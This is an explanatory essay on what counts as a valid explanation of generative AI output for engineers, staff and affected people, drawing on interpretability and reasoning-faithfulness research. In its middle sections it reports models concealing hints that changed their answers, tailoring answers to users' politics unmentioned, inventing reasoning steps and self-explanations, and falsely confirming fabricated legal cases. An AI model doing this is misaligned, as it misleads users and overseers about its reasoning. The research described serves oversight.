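# What Counts as a Valid Explanation of Generative AI Output for Different User Groups

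## What it means to explain a generated output

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or sound in response to a request, usually a written prompt. Explainable AI research tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems do. For most of its history, the field has explained labels or scores, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour or how risky an applicant is. Generative systems produce whole documents, and different people want them explained for quite different purposes.

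In a hypothetical case, a travel insurer uses a language model to draft replies to claims. A woman claims for a camera stolen on a night train. On the form, she writes that she had fallen asleep with the bag on the rack above her seat. The model drafts the reply, "We cannot pay for the camera, because your policy does not cover items left unattended." A claims handler glances at the draft and sends it.

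An engineer who finds the letter in a log will ask whether the model took the sentence about unattended items from the policy document that the software should have attached to the prompt, or from patterns in thousands of other insurance letters. The handler may ask whether the clause exists and whether it covers a passenger asleep under her own bag. The claimant will ask why the insurer refused her and what she could send that would change the answer. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and here it differs from person to person. The engineer wants to understand the behaviour of a system, the handler one output, and the claimant a decision that people made based on that output.

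Each of them belongs to a different user group, meaning people who share a role, a purpose and a level of knowledge in relation to an AI system. The claimant counts as a user here even though she never used the model herself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls people in her position indirect stakeholders and gives the example of a patient whose doctor takes clinical notes with a language model.

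### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, turns each one into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Some of that arithmetic is a step called attention, which computes how much weight each position in the text should give to other positions. At the end the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, as an estimate of what comes next. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A letter of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. For a prompt c and a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probabilities multiply:

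P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after "does not cover items left" the model gives "unattended" a probability of 0.8 and "in" a probability of 0.1. Then about one draft in ten continues with something like "in a vehicle", and the rest of the draft has to fit that wording. So part of the explanation for why the model wrote a particular sentence is that it picks words at random, according to these probabilities.

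The probabilities come from training, which Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, describes as having up to three phases. The model first learns to predict missing or following words across a large body of text. It then learns from examples to follow instructions, and is often adjusted further using people's rankings of its answers. Developers choose the data and the training goals, but they don't write individual rules, such as one about luggage. The training procedure sets the model's parameters, which number in the hundreds of billions in the largest models.

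This is the source of opacity: nobody, the developers included, can read the computation off in terms that people understand. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review of the research, traces the difficulty to several features of these systems. They work through abstract internal representations that have no obvious meaning. They reach an output by many random steps. Their abilities are spread across the network, so that researchers struggle to pin an effect on particular parameters. And many systems feed the model documents from outside, which adds one more thing that might have caused the output. (In the insurer's case, that last one matters most.)

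Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity. Schneider points out that outsiders cannot access the internals or training data of the most widely used commercial models. A company could end this secrecy by publishing both, but its models would still be opaque.

### A missing word and a press release

Attention weights seem promising as a source of reasons because they are numbers inside the model that relate one piece of text to another. The Alan Turing Institute's *Situated Explanations*, part of an online course, compares two prompts to show how much these weights can explain. One asks the model to complete "Mark is looking for ... keys." The other asks for a press release on the quarterly earnings of Widgets Inc., whose profits are up 20% from the last quarter.

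The word "his" is enough to fill the gap, and the words that matter are probably "Mark" and "keys". A developer who sees heavy weight on "Mark" can swap in other names, or put a doctor or a nurse in the sentence, to check whether the model ties a gender to a job.

Thousands of different press releases would satisfy the prompt, and the model produced this one through a sequence of hundreds of token choices. Attention weights exist for every one of those tokens, in every layer, but they leave what the Institute calls a "radically underdetermined explanation", because the same weights are compatible with many accounts of why the release reads as it does. If the release opens with a boast or invents a cheerful quotation from the chief executive, the weights show which positions the model drew on at each step, but not what it did with the information there. The same limit applies to "his", but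 that question is so small that knowing roughly which positions the model drew on nearly answers it.

### Convincing, true, usable, readable

Suppose the engineer in the camera example finds that the software failed to attach the policy, and that the model wrote the exclusion from general patterns in insurance letters.

Now the handler asks the model why it refused the claim, and it answers, "I compared the circumstances with the exclusions in section 4 of the policy." This is a self-explanation, a model's own account of why it gave an output. It has high plausibility, meaning that it convinces the reader. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the output, and this one has none because the prompt contained no section 4. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, warns of fluent, persuasive accounts that miss the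 computations behind the answer. It also treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

A technical trace leading back to the empty slot where the policy belonged would be faithful, but the handler could do nothing with it. A better explanation for her and the claimant is "The system that drafted this letter did not have your policy; you can ask for a person to review the claim." This explanation has actionability, meaning that it helps someone decide or act well, though it includes almost nothing about the model's arithmetic. It can still fail on accessibility, which is whether the recipient can perceive and understand it, given their language, schooling, disability, time and device. For example, a claimant who uses a screen reader may be unable to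 read it if the insurer sends it as a scanned image.

Schneider treats plausibility, persuasiveness and understandability as one quality. They are better treated separately, because the claimant may understand a sentence but not believe it.

How these qualities trade off is disputed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without technical training, and they propose that language models could translate between faithful and accessible explanations. They also describe self-explanations as questionably faithful yet potentially highly actionable, which seems to conflict with their view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Both views can be right, because the need for faithfulness depends on what an explanation claims. "I applied section 4" is a claim about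 the model, so it must be faithful to be true. But the handler can check "The policy excludes unattended items" by opening the policy, whatever happened inside the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest that people should treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as reports of the model's reasoning.

### Why-questions

The idea that one event can need several explanations is much older than language models. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory on it in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. He uses Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a death on the road. A physician gives the cause as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the bend. All of these can be true, but they do not simply add up to one large explanation,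 because the planner imagines the same brakes on a road without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder leaves the shrubs in place and imagines better brakes.

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the question's wording doesn't show all of its parts. The topic is the fact in question. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the person has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not somebody else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back. "Because he was hungry" answers only the last. The relevance relation is the kind of factor that would count as an answer. A father who asks why the porch light is on normally wants to hear that guests are coming, but if he and his son are rewiring the house, he wants to hear about the switch.

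*20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the formal version. With topic Pₖ, contrast class X and relevance relation R, an answer has the form "Pₖ in contrast to the rest of X because A", where A stands in relation R to the topic and its alternatives. Pₖ and A must be true, the other members of X must be false, and A must favour Pₖ over them, that is, make it more probable than its rivals. The insurer's letter then gives rise to at least these questions:

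| Who asks | Topic | Contrast | What counts as relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | The draft cites an exclusion | A draft that quotes the attached policy | Parts of the software she can repair |
| Handler | The draft refuses payment | A draft that approves it | The policy wording and the facts on the form |
| Claimant | The insurer refused her | The insurer paying her | Facts and rules she can dispute or document |

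Van Fraassen argues that even an omniscient being's complete information would not by itself explain anything, though it would let that being answer any particular question. This bears on opacity because a file with every parameter and every intermediate number from the camera letter would likewise contain everything about the computation without answering anyone's question.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It finds that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. They rarely want the complete cause, and they select one or two causes from a possibly endless list, with some bias. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, and they fit an explanation to what they believe the other person already knows. The preference for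 causes over statistics is a problem for explaining a language model by its probabilities. "The model gave 'unattended' a probability of 0.8" is true, but it doesn't help the claimant understand why the model chose that word. Most of this evidence comes from people explaining everyday events to each other, so Miller's argument that it extends to machines still needs testing case by case.

*Explainable AI* (2017), an earlier short paper by Miller and colleagues, points out that a person can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing every cause, because the answer requires only the difference between two cases. This helps when the model is opaque, since the engineer can discover that the exclusion disappears once the policy is attached without understanding billions of parameters. She must run the comparison many times because of the random draw. She also needs to know which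 contrast the other person has in mind, which the paper concedes can be hard to find out.

### A working definition, and an objection to it

A valid explanation is true, answers the question the person asked, and supports what they have to do next. The model's story about section 4 is not valid because it is false. The technical trace is true and may be what the engineer asked for, but it does not answer the handler's question. The Turing Institute uses the term "situated explanation" for one that is chosen and worded for the setting and the person asking. Sometimes such an explanation will be more about how an organisation built and tested a system than about why it produced one result.

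One objection to the definition is that it makes truth depend on the audience. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a version of this objection to van Fraassen in 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that nothing restricts the relevance relation, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reports the related criticism that van Fraassen describes the relation only through a few examples. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) raises a similar worry about explainable AI: if the aim is just to make more oncologists trust a diagnostic system, why not offer them a "hypnotizing explanation"?

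Van Fraassen replies that context selects only among factors that science already counts as relevant, which rules out the stars. The Encyclopedia presents this reply as plausible but rather thin, because it depends mostly on whatever current science accepts.

The definition of validity needs only the claim that people's interests may determine which question is being asked, which traditional theories of explanation readily accept. It doesn't need the more controversial claim that interests also determine whether an answer explains a fully stated question. The Encyclopedia's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* point out that explanations often stop seeming relative once the missing part of the question is written out. If the question is "why did the insurer refuse this claim instead of paying it?", the answer "because the handler sent a draft that nobody had checked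 against the policy" is true or false for the engineer, the claimant and the chief executive alike. They differ in whether they asked that question and whether they can use the answer. A hypnotizing explanation fails for all of them if it is false, however well it works.

In a harder case, the insurer might tell the claimant that her being asleep contributed to the refusal, which is true and relevant, but leave out the missing policy. She would then try to prove that she was awake, when she should be asking for a review. Only the last condition in the definition, that an explanation support what she has to do next, rules out this explanation.

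### What generative systems added

In an early survey of explaining generative AI, Schneider (2024) describes how much more there is to explain than with a classifier. A yes-or-no classifier outputs one bit, which represents a single decision, while a generated image or text can run to millions of bits, with a decision behind each aspect. Nobody could absorb the reasons for all these decisions. Schneider therefore separates explanations of one attribute of an output, such as its tone, from explanations of the whole, and expects users to steer towards the attributes they care about. Schneider also notes that the users have changed: older systems tended to serve one trained group, while chatbot users might now range from schoolchildren to elderly people with little experience of computers.

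*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) explains a single attribute of the output. It takes a characteristic that a separate classifier can detect, such as fabricated content, and looks for what in the prompt leads the output to show it. This is a contrastive question, but the only contrast is between outputs that have the characteristic and outputs that don't. Such an explanation would suit the insurer's engineer well, but it would be less useful to the claimant unless the characteristic was refusal of the claim.

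*Explainable Generative AI* covers 18 earlier reviews and 45 primary studies and finds that the field still relies heavily on methods designed for classifiers, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Ziems and colleagues add that these methods are computationally impractical for models with billions of parameters, and that techniques specific to language models often prioritize plausibility over faithfulness.

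The 2026 review argues that an explanation of a generative system should account for the range of outputs the system could plausibly produce, rather than justify one particular output. This makes sense for an engineer, since the next run may produce a different output, but it is less helpful to the claimant, who received one letter. The review's search ended in April 2025 and excluded preprints, so it misses recent work in a fast-moving field. Among the studies it covered, it found no agreed way to evaluate explanations, and many of those studies were still experiments in which end users had little part in judging the result.

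## What can be known about why a model produced an output

An explanation is much easier to judge when someone already knows what the model did. Researchers rarely know this, but a team at Anthropic worked out a good part of it for one sum (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They looked inside their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, while it answered 36+59 without writing out any working. When they then asked the model how it had got 95, its answer did not match what they had found.

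### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers describe the network's activity in terms of features, which are internal signals that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a number that ends in 9 or a number somewhere near 60. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues sort the features active on this sum into three paths, which run at the same time:

- A rough path deals only with size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feed a feature for that pair of sizes, which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
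- A middle path also deals with size, but somewhat more precisely.
- A last-digit path ignores size. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for exactly that pair of endings, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the paths together push the model to output it.

The pair features work like entries in a memorised addition table, and the network needs them for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and switches on when the total is above a threshold. Let f(a, b) be that total, minus the threshold, when the model adds a and b. Because each number makes its own separate contribution to the total,

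f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should switch on for 1+4 and 2+3, so its input must be positive for both. In a single step, each digit contributes to that input separately, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. At least one of the last two inputs must then be positive too, and the feature would wrongly switch on for that pair. The network therefore can't get from two digits to their sum in one step, and the pair features supply the step in between.

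To check that the paths were real, the researchers suppressed some of the features in them. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The size paths still put the sum in the nineties, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Better evidence comes from a text with no sum in it. The feature for the endings 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

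When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had used the method taught in schools, adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer 95 within that same conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not made the model switch to the school method. They attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but its way of adding came directly from the training procedure, which adjusts the network until its answers are right.

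The schoolbook explanation of addition is a good answer for a child who wants to know how to add, and is false only as an account of what this model did.

### How the tracing works, and how much it catches

A network's individual units, called neurons, are poor guides to why a model produced an output because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second set of components, called features, to imitate part of the network. They use up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only a hundred or so are active on any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it.

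Software then draws an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token, with arrows running from feature to feature. The strength of an arrow is A = a × w, where a is how active the first feature is and w is how strongly it connects to the second. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to the total that determines whether it switches on. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph to about a tenth of its features, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. People then group the remaining features by hand.

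The finished map describes the imitation, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by turning features up or down in the original model. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the map shows an intermediate step for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

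The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased selection of successes. On prompts chosen to exclude easy ones, the imitation of a small test model picked the same next token as the original about half the time. The maps also take attention as given, so they show that information moved from one word to another but not why. An imitation may also reach the right output through a different process than the original model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding the map for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort.

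Tracing also requires the model's parameters, which for a commercial model only the developer has. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) gave outsiders software for tracing models whose parameters are public. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the maps, lists Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-1B and Qwen3-4B as supported, all of them very small models. The insurer's engineer from the camera example could use these tools only if her company ran such a model itself. Each map would cover only one token of the letter, so she would also have to choose a token worth spending hours on, probably the one where the refusal begins.

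### Planting a hint

Tracing can also sometimes check a model's written working. In Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out how it found the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When given a wrong hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led to it.

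Newer models write much longer working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Because few people can look inside these models, most researchers test the traces from outside:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
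4. They count how many of those traces mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), in 39%. Young repeated the design in *Lie to Me* (2026) with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning traces for 69.7% of the 10,276 changed answers, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint came from an illicitly obtained answer key, but 35.5% when the hint was a statement that the model had picked that option in an earlier conversation.

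DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young lists more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement as likely reasons. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with one language model as judge, but 98.9% on the same traces with a combination of keyword search and three other judges. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a particular model. The finding that every model failed to mention some hints that had changed its answer is more robust.

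Someone who sees only the final answer is less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword count found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. But the models were instructed to select exactly one answer, and short answers leave little room to mention the hint, so brevity may explain some of the gap.

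*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether, when an assistant slants its answer to suit a user's leanings, its trace records a decision to do so. This kind of influence is closer to everyday use than a professor's opinion pasted into an exam question. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's politics appear either in the message or in material that a software tool fetches, and are either summarized plainly or only implied, as in a browser history.

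The traces of all 15 models recorded this less often when the cue was only implied. They also recorded it less often when the cue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed that second gap in seven models and widened it in four. The traces were least informative when information came through a tool, and many companies' assistants work mainly from documents that software fetches for them. Gema and colleagues checked what the trace reported but did not test whether the trace produced the answer.

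*Biases in the Blind Spot (2026)* applies the approach to hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It searches for characteristics of an application that shift a model's yes-or-no decisions but are not mentioned in the trace. A rejected applicant who read the trace would not see these characteristics and so would not know to object to them.

### Asking about a reason in plain sight

In all these tests the cause lies in the prompt. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the cause in the trace instead. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which Albert Einstein almost always appears. Then they planted a sentence at the start of the trace, written as if the model were thinking it, that gave a reason to leave him out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific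 groups had co-opted his name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. Items that had appeared on over 99% of the lists then appeared on only 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason. So at least some of what a trace contains affects the answer.

The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out and counted how many replies presented the planted reason as the model's own.

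| Model | Gave an extreme reason | Gave a plausible reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Other replies gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. The rates are probably somewhat too low, because the criterion was strict and the follow-up question went to all 30,000 altered runs, including those where the item had stayed on the list. Including those runs matters most for DeepSeek-R1. Even so, a low rate is striking because the reason was written out in words, and reporting it required no knowledge of the network's internals.

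### Does silence about a hint make a trace false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint tests because a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. Any trace has to leave things out to fit an enormous computation into a few paragraphs. They applied other tests to traces from small models, using only traces that had failed the hint test. One test replaced the trace with three dots, and another altered the model's parameters so that it "unlearned" one step of the reasoning. Both checked whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of these traces passed at least one of the other tests.

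They also sampled many traces for the same question. Suppose n of them followed the hint and c of those mention it. The chance that at least one mention turns up in a random selection of k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 traces out of 20 mention the hint, a reader of one trace has a 10% chance of seeing a mention, and a reader of ten has a 76% chance. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 90% at sixteen traces. With hints hidden in formatting or in data tags, extra traces hardly helped, and Zaman and Srivastava take this difference as a sign that the measure separates incomplete traces from unfaithful ones.

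The objection is right about the word "unfaithful", but it is most useful to developers, who can draw sixteen traces when a patient or claimant gets only one. An incomplete account, such as the insurer's, which left out the missing policy, can be true in every sentence and still lead someone to seek the wrong remedy.

A trace can also mislead about which of its steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by rerunning the model many times from the point just before the step and from the point just after it:

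importance = P(same final answer | trace including the step) − P(same final answer | trace up to the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the probability. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign in the coordinates of one point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42. The wording of the two remarks does not show this difference. Language models that judged which steps mattered did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible with the data. Du and colleagues mostly studied mathematics problems and models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to a long trace about a tax question.

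In one study, a model was often already likely to reach the right answer before it had written anything. The share of responses where this happened rose from 24% to 61% with the model's longer reasoning mode switched on. Much of the reasoning written out in these responses leads to an answer that was already likely.

### "I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour"

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own output cannot reflect how that output was produced. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, the parameters or the internal activity that produced the output. Sarkar argues that the model has no access to any of these when it writes the explanation, even if the user asks for the answer and the explanation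 in one prompt. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain.

A group of New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which generated a response stating that the cases were real and available in legal databases. Searching those databases would have shown that the cases were not there.

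Sarkar would allow exoplanations, because they can help a person think. Under Sarkar's proposal, a system asked for an explanation would first give a disclaimer ("I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour") and then offer arguments for and against its output, clearly labelled as such. For claims about the output, Sarkar prefers checks that don't rely on the model's own statements, such as links to sources that the reader can open.

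Sarkar's claim that accurate self-explanation is impossible in theory seems too strong. Attention lets a model use numbers it computed at earlier words when it produces later ones, so some information from the original calculation is still available when the model explains its sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not use that information when it explained 36+59, but this failure doesn't show that models never could.

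There is some evidence that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes that it doesn't know something, the statement can partly reflect a real internal state. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features in the model that are active by default and push it to reply that it can't answer. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers. When the question is about an invented person called Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the group, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model made up a sport for Batkin, in some cases chess.

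This self-knowledge is crude. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually brought back the refusal. These features seem to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact. A user might therefore give some weight to "I don't know" but much less to a confident answer about a moderately well-known person.

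Training appears to affect what models report about themselves. In Young's test, two models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, acknowledged hints in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases, and model size in general predicted very little. Young also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which extra training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between what a model wrote and what it did. Qwen3-235B's 70.9% in the Einstein experiment of Hao and colleagues also suggests that a model can report a cause that appears in its own text, although the same model mostly did not report the extreme reasons. These results cover narrow kinds of report, in tests where the researchers knew the right answer. A user who asks a chatbot why it recommended one pension over another has no known answer to check the explanation against.

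### What the tests take for granted

Herrewijnen and colleagues agree with Sarkar that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, but they also doubt the tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Many of those tests change the input, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation names as important, and check whether the output changes. These tests depend on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020, before the current generation of chatbots.

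One assumption is that two models give the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Even a single language model may give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice, so one run proves little. Another assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer. Asking for an explanation can also change it, so the explained answer may not be the one the model would otherwise have given.

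The last assumption is that each part of the input contributes separately. Suppose the woman with the stolen camera had also sent her claim in late. Her claim would still be refused after deleting the sentence about sleeping, because lateness is enough for a refusal, and someone relying on a deletion test would wrongly conclude that her being asleep played no part. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the input. Some models still predict whether a review is positive after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling.

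These criticisms apply to the hint tests too. A hint is a change to the prompt, and any change can shift an answer. With four options, a shift unrelated to the hint's content would still land on the hinted option about one time in three. A trace that didn't attribute the answer to the hint would then be accurate, but the test would count it as unfaithful. Researchers can reduce this problem by running each question several times and by testing a hint-free sentence of similar length as a comparison. Young ran each unhinted question once. The method of Du and colleagues avoids part of the problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged and repeats the run from the same point 50 times. The criticism is a good reason to distrust precise rates from single runs. In the Einstein experiment, however, items went from appearing in nearly every list to appearing in a small minority in two of the three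 models, and that effect is too large to be noise of this kind.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that explanations must be actionable as well as faithful. Actionability cannot replace faithfulness, even though faithfulness is hard to establish, because a person who acts on a false account of the model may fix the wrong thing. They propose using a language model to translate faithful explanations into plain words, then verifying the result, because the translation may omit or invent causes. Where no faithful explanation is available, it is safer to make no claims about the model's reasoning and instead give people statements they can check.

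### An artist's question

Pictures raise the same problems, along with the question of where the model's abilities came from. Suppose an illustrator sees a poster for a seaside festival that the organisers made with an image generator. The heavy outlines, the grey-green water and the gulls with bent wings all look like her work. When she asks why, she may want to know whether somebody typed her name into the prompt, where the gulls came from, or whether the company trained its model on her drawings. Each of these questions needs different evidence.

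Many image generators start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. At each step, attention layers compute weights for how much each patch of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. Software can add up one word's weights over all steps and layers to make a heat map, in which the areas of the picture most closely linked to that word are brightest. If the prompt was "poster of a harbour with seagulls", the map for "seagulls" should highlight the birds. The illustrator can learn from it which word the gulls are linked to, but not why they have bent wings. A style is spread over the whole picture, so even if the organisers had typed her name, the map for it might be a vague glow everywhere. Heat maps have the same limit as the attention weights for the press release.

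Perturbation methods change the prompt and watch what happens to the output. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, presents a version for text generators and for models that edit a picture on instruction. It works like this:

1. The software makes several dozen variants of the prompt by leaving out or altering words, and runs the model on each.
2. It measures how far each output has moved from the original, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another.
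3. It gives more weight to variants that stay close to the original prompt.
4. It fits a simple linear formula that predicts the change in the output from the words present.

If z₁ to zₙ record which words a variant contains, the formula is

predicted change = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ

and each θ shows how much influence its word has. For the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", variants that keep "snowing" produce snowy scenes and variants without it don't. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial systems.

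This is good evidence on whether somebody typed her name and whether it made a difference. If the organisers' prompt contains her name, they can remove it, rerun the prompt several times to allow for random noise, and see whether the outlines and bent wings disappear. The illustrator can't do this alone because she doesn't have the prompt and may not have access to the same version of the model. Dehghani's formula also adds up separate contributions from each word, an assumption that Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt. For example, "ink" and "seaside" might bring out her style only in combination.

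If her name was not in the prompt, examining the prompt cannot show whether the model learned from her work. She needs training-data tracing, a group of procedures that vary widely in strength. The simplest is to search the training data for her pictures and for close matches to the poster. A near copy would be strong evidence that the model had memorised it. If the search finds her pictures but no near copy, the model had the chance to learn from them, but the resemblance could still have another source.

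The most direct test of influence would be to train the model again without her pictures, give it the same prompts and compare the results. For a large model, this is far too expensive to do for one artist. Researchers instead estimate the effect by calculating how the model's parameters would have shifted if a training picture had counted slightly less, and how that shift would have changed the output. The estimate depends on approximations that become less reliable as networks grow.

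Even a perfect test of her drawings' influence might mislead the illustrator. If two hundred imitators have posted pictures in her style, the model could learn the style from them, and removing her own drawings would change very little. The test would correctly show that her drawings had almost no influence on the training, even though the style came from her. All these procedures also require the training data, which companies usually keep to themselves, so she depends on the developer to run the search or let somebody else do it.

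### What each kind of evidence is good for

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report (self-explanations and reasoning traces) | Arguments to check against the world; clues about what influenced an answer | Whether the model used those reasons, and what it left out | Anyone, if they treat it as unverified |
| Input attribution (heat maps and perturbation) | Which parts of a prompt an output depends on | How the model used them, and where its abilities came from | Anyone with the prompt, for perturbation; people with the model's internals, for heat maps |
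| Internal tracing | Some of the steps that led to one token | Most of the computation, and most long outputs | Developers, and researchers with open-weight models |
| Training-data tracing | Whether a work was in the data; an estimate of its effect | Whether a style came from one artist or from her imitators | Developers, and outsiders to whom they give the data |

People who receive an output usually have only the first of these and rely on other people's reports for the rest. For many practical questions, the best evidence lies outside the model. The engineer in the camera case can find the empty slot in the log of what the software sent to the model. If the insurer hasn't kept the log, she can't learn what was in the prompt that day by studying the model.

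## Professionals who must check the output: software engineers and customer support staff

Software engineers and customer support staff can often check generated output against evidence from outside the model. An engineer can run generated code to see what it does, and a support worker can compare a generated answer with the company's help pages before reading it to a customer. Both are also responsible for the result, so they need an explanation mainly to help them decide whether to accept the output.

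### The workshops of 2022

Early coding assistants suggested a line or a function at a time. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine online workshops with 43 people from a large international technology company to find out what engineers wanted explained about these assistants. The paper calls all the participants software engineers, but only 17 had that job title, and the rest included data scientists, researchers and software architects. Each workshop covered one of three uses: turning a plain-English request into code, completing partly written code, or translating code between programming languages.

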